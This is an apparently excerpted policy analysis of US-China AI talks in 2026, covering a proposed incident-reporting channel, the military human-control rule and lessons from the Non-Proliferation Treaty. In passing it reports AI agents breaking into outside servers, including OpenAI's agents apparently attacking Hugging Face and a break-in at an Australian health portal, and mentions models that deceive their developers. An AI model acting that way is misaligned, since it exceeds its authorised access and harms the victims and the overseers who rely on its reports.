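Talks resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, confirming earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching statement from Washington. The first session took place in September, days before Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times'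 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session.

The leaders then approved a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese official reports continued to call it AI. A treaty would need an agreed term for its subject, which the two governments lacked even for their own dialogue.

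Bessent described the plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying he had begun the work at Trump's direction, so the dialogue at least has the president's authority.

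Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the rule in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a person. A missile-defence battery that fires automatically at incoming rockets would break the first version but not the third.

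The rule appears only in Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the summit. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, saying only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Lima sentence is narrower, but both governments have endorsed it.

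#### Whether the November round took place

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next round of talks and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, and no result is on record. Officials may have met without saying so, or the round may have been postponed because relations worsened over advanced chips, the subject closest to AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said that such rules were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Hong Kong site HK01.

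The same ministry announced the first AI session. Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks helps by giving it senior leaders who meet often. But any quarrel over chips or tariffs then immediately affects the AI talks, and the trade and finance officials in charge have never had to define a loss of control.

### What an incident channel needs

The September agreement provides for a channel but gives almost no detail on how it will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the missing parts to VOA.

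1. **Reports at home.** Each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on what it doesn't know. The United States has no federal duty of this kind. California makes large developers report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. California's definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would have had to qualify under another clause, on models that deceive their developer. China has reporting duties for cybersecurity incidents, some with deadlines of hours, but they mainly concern damage to networks inside China. A Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into a foreign server might not be covered.
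2. **A threshold.** The governments must then agree on what to report to each other. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to settle on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Before the summit, the American side proposed incidents that threaten national security. An agent that quietly copied files from a Chinese ministry would meet Triolo's test, might meet the American one and would fail Chan's. The break-in at the Australian health portal would meet none of them, since it did not affect either country.
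3. **Staff.** Someone with technical training must receive the message, judge it and answer at any hour. The American testing centre evaluates models and has no duty officers for this purpose, and its Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes. Triolo thinks existing safety institutions or new regulators could do the job. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that a report touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

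The drafters would also need a rule that lets the side under attack ask questions through the channel and obliges the other side to investigate and reply. OpenAI dated the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Had the victim been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have seen an attack from American servers for a week while Washington had nothing to report. A duty to reply within a few hours would help more than better equipment. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call between the defence chiefs.

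Secrecy is harder to handle because a useful report explains how an agent got in, which may reveal a weakness in either side's systems. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

A good model for the text is the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. It has nine short articles. Each country promised to tell the other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" with a nuclear weapon that might lead to war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. They also promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. The agreement took effect on signature, without a vote in the Senate.

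An AI version would be a small drafting task with most of the parts of a treaty: a definition, a duty in national law, a deadline, a rule on confidential information and an office to run it. Each side could also partly check the other's compliance. An AI agent that breaks into a Chinese server leaves traces there, so Beijing would know whether Washington had reported the break-in. Neither government has a comparable way to confirm that the other is keeping to a limit on training.

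### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, is the best-known treaty that two rivals drafted for everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union each put forward a draft in 1965. They disagreed mainly about a plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO members, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany some control over the weapons. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two countries privately agreed on the central articles.

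On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, gave it separate but identically worded drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III, on inspections, was blank because they had not agreed whether the IAEA or Europe's nuclear agency, Euratom, should inspect Western Europe. Presenting separate drafts let each government say it was proposing its own text, and leaving the article blank let the other delegations start work on the rest.

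Those delegations changed the text considerably. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico pressed for an article on it and for a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the next draft, in January 1968, included versions of both. Sweden got the words "at an early date" into the disarmament article. Italy objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text set a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. The General Assembly won further changes before it endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968, less than a year after the identical drafts, by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

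Some of the conditions behind that success are missing today:

| Condition in 1965–68 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both drafters feared the same spread of a technology to others | Partly: both fear loss of control and criminal use, but Bessent counts Chinese models among the dangers |
| They had removed their main quarrel | No: the dispute over chips grew in November |
| They chaired a forum where other states could amend the text | No: they talk alone, inside trade negotiations |
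| An inspectorate existed | No: the safety institutes have no right to inspect, and their network excludes China |
| The main new duties fell on other states | No: limits on frontier AI would fall first on the drafters' own companies |

The last row matters most because the superpowers asked other countries to give up weapons those countries did not yet have, whereas Washington and Beijing would be limiting industries they are trying to expand. The superpowers have also accepted limits on themselves. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A similar approach to AI would begin with what each side can observe for itself, which again points to incidents.

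### Ceiling or foundation

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, neither country wants to slow down, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent has likewise said that the United States "must stay ahead". Chan, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

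Chan also thinks the American lead creates an opening for talks, because Trump's confidence in it gives him room to approve them. If so, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could close that opening. The more hopeful experts ask for modest steps. Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) after the May summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin in November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next topic be what developers must do before release. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent, two weeks earlier, had said he expected.

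Officials could also borrow definitions from the unofficial talks that American and Chinese experts have held regularly on AI and security. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, the experts worked through scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers and to understand each other's terms for "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

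McGuire's view fits the evidence better so far. Since September, Bessent has said he expects the two sides to exchange testing practices, and American officials have described a military understanding that China has not publicly confirmed. A shared written definition of an incident would be the first good reason to doubt McGuire. It would take a few pages, require no Senate vote and leave both countries free to train whatever models they like. If they cannot agree on that definition in 2027, a joint draft on training limits is not a realistic prospect.

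### The objection from everyone else

Other governments would object that two states had written the rules for a technology that affects them all. In early 1967 Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the chancellor of West Germany, an American ally, complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow. India has never joined the NPT, which it calls discriminatory, and Brazil did not join until 1998. China makes the same point about AI. Asked in September whether its dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for global governance, China's foreign ministry answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

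The objection applies more strongly to a finished text than to a first draft. Most states accepted the NPT partly because Mexico, Sweden and others could point to articles they had changed. Other states would likewise need enough time to amend an AI draft, and a forum where their amendments could succeed. India and Brazil would probably ask for guaranteed access to models and chips, as Mexico asked for nuclear technology. European governments would want a say in the limits on models their companies depend on. The United States and China could still refuse to change the limits, but they would have to give their reasons in public.

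In a joint draft, Washington and Beijing might also agree to keep frontier AI out of other countries' hands while doing little about their own, a danger that the NPT's critics would recognise. On 20 November, according to Frudd, Trump suggested that no other country was close to the United States or China and said that "whoever wins SI wins". Governments that think this way could easily write a draft that restricts all other countries.

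### What the two could draft

The United States has unmatched technical capacity and is the only state with direct authority over most leading developers. Its legitimacy as a drafter has fallen since 2024 because it now rejects the forums where other states would give it a mandate. It is not neutral, and its only channel to Beijing is talks that have not yet produced a shared text. It could supply much of the technical annex, but a treaty it wrote alone would probably reflect its wish to stay ahead.

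A joint draft by the United States and China would solve the problem of access to the major AI powers, since each would be bound by text it had helped write. The two countries also have nearly all the technical capacity that matters. But they would not be neutral towards third countries and would have no mandate from them, so they should jointly draft the limits on training and release and leave the chair, the host and the articles on benefits to others. They could use the 1967 method of submitting identical drafts, each presented as its own, with blanks where they still disagree. They would do best to start with the incident agreement, whose definition and reporting rules other states could later join.
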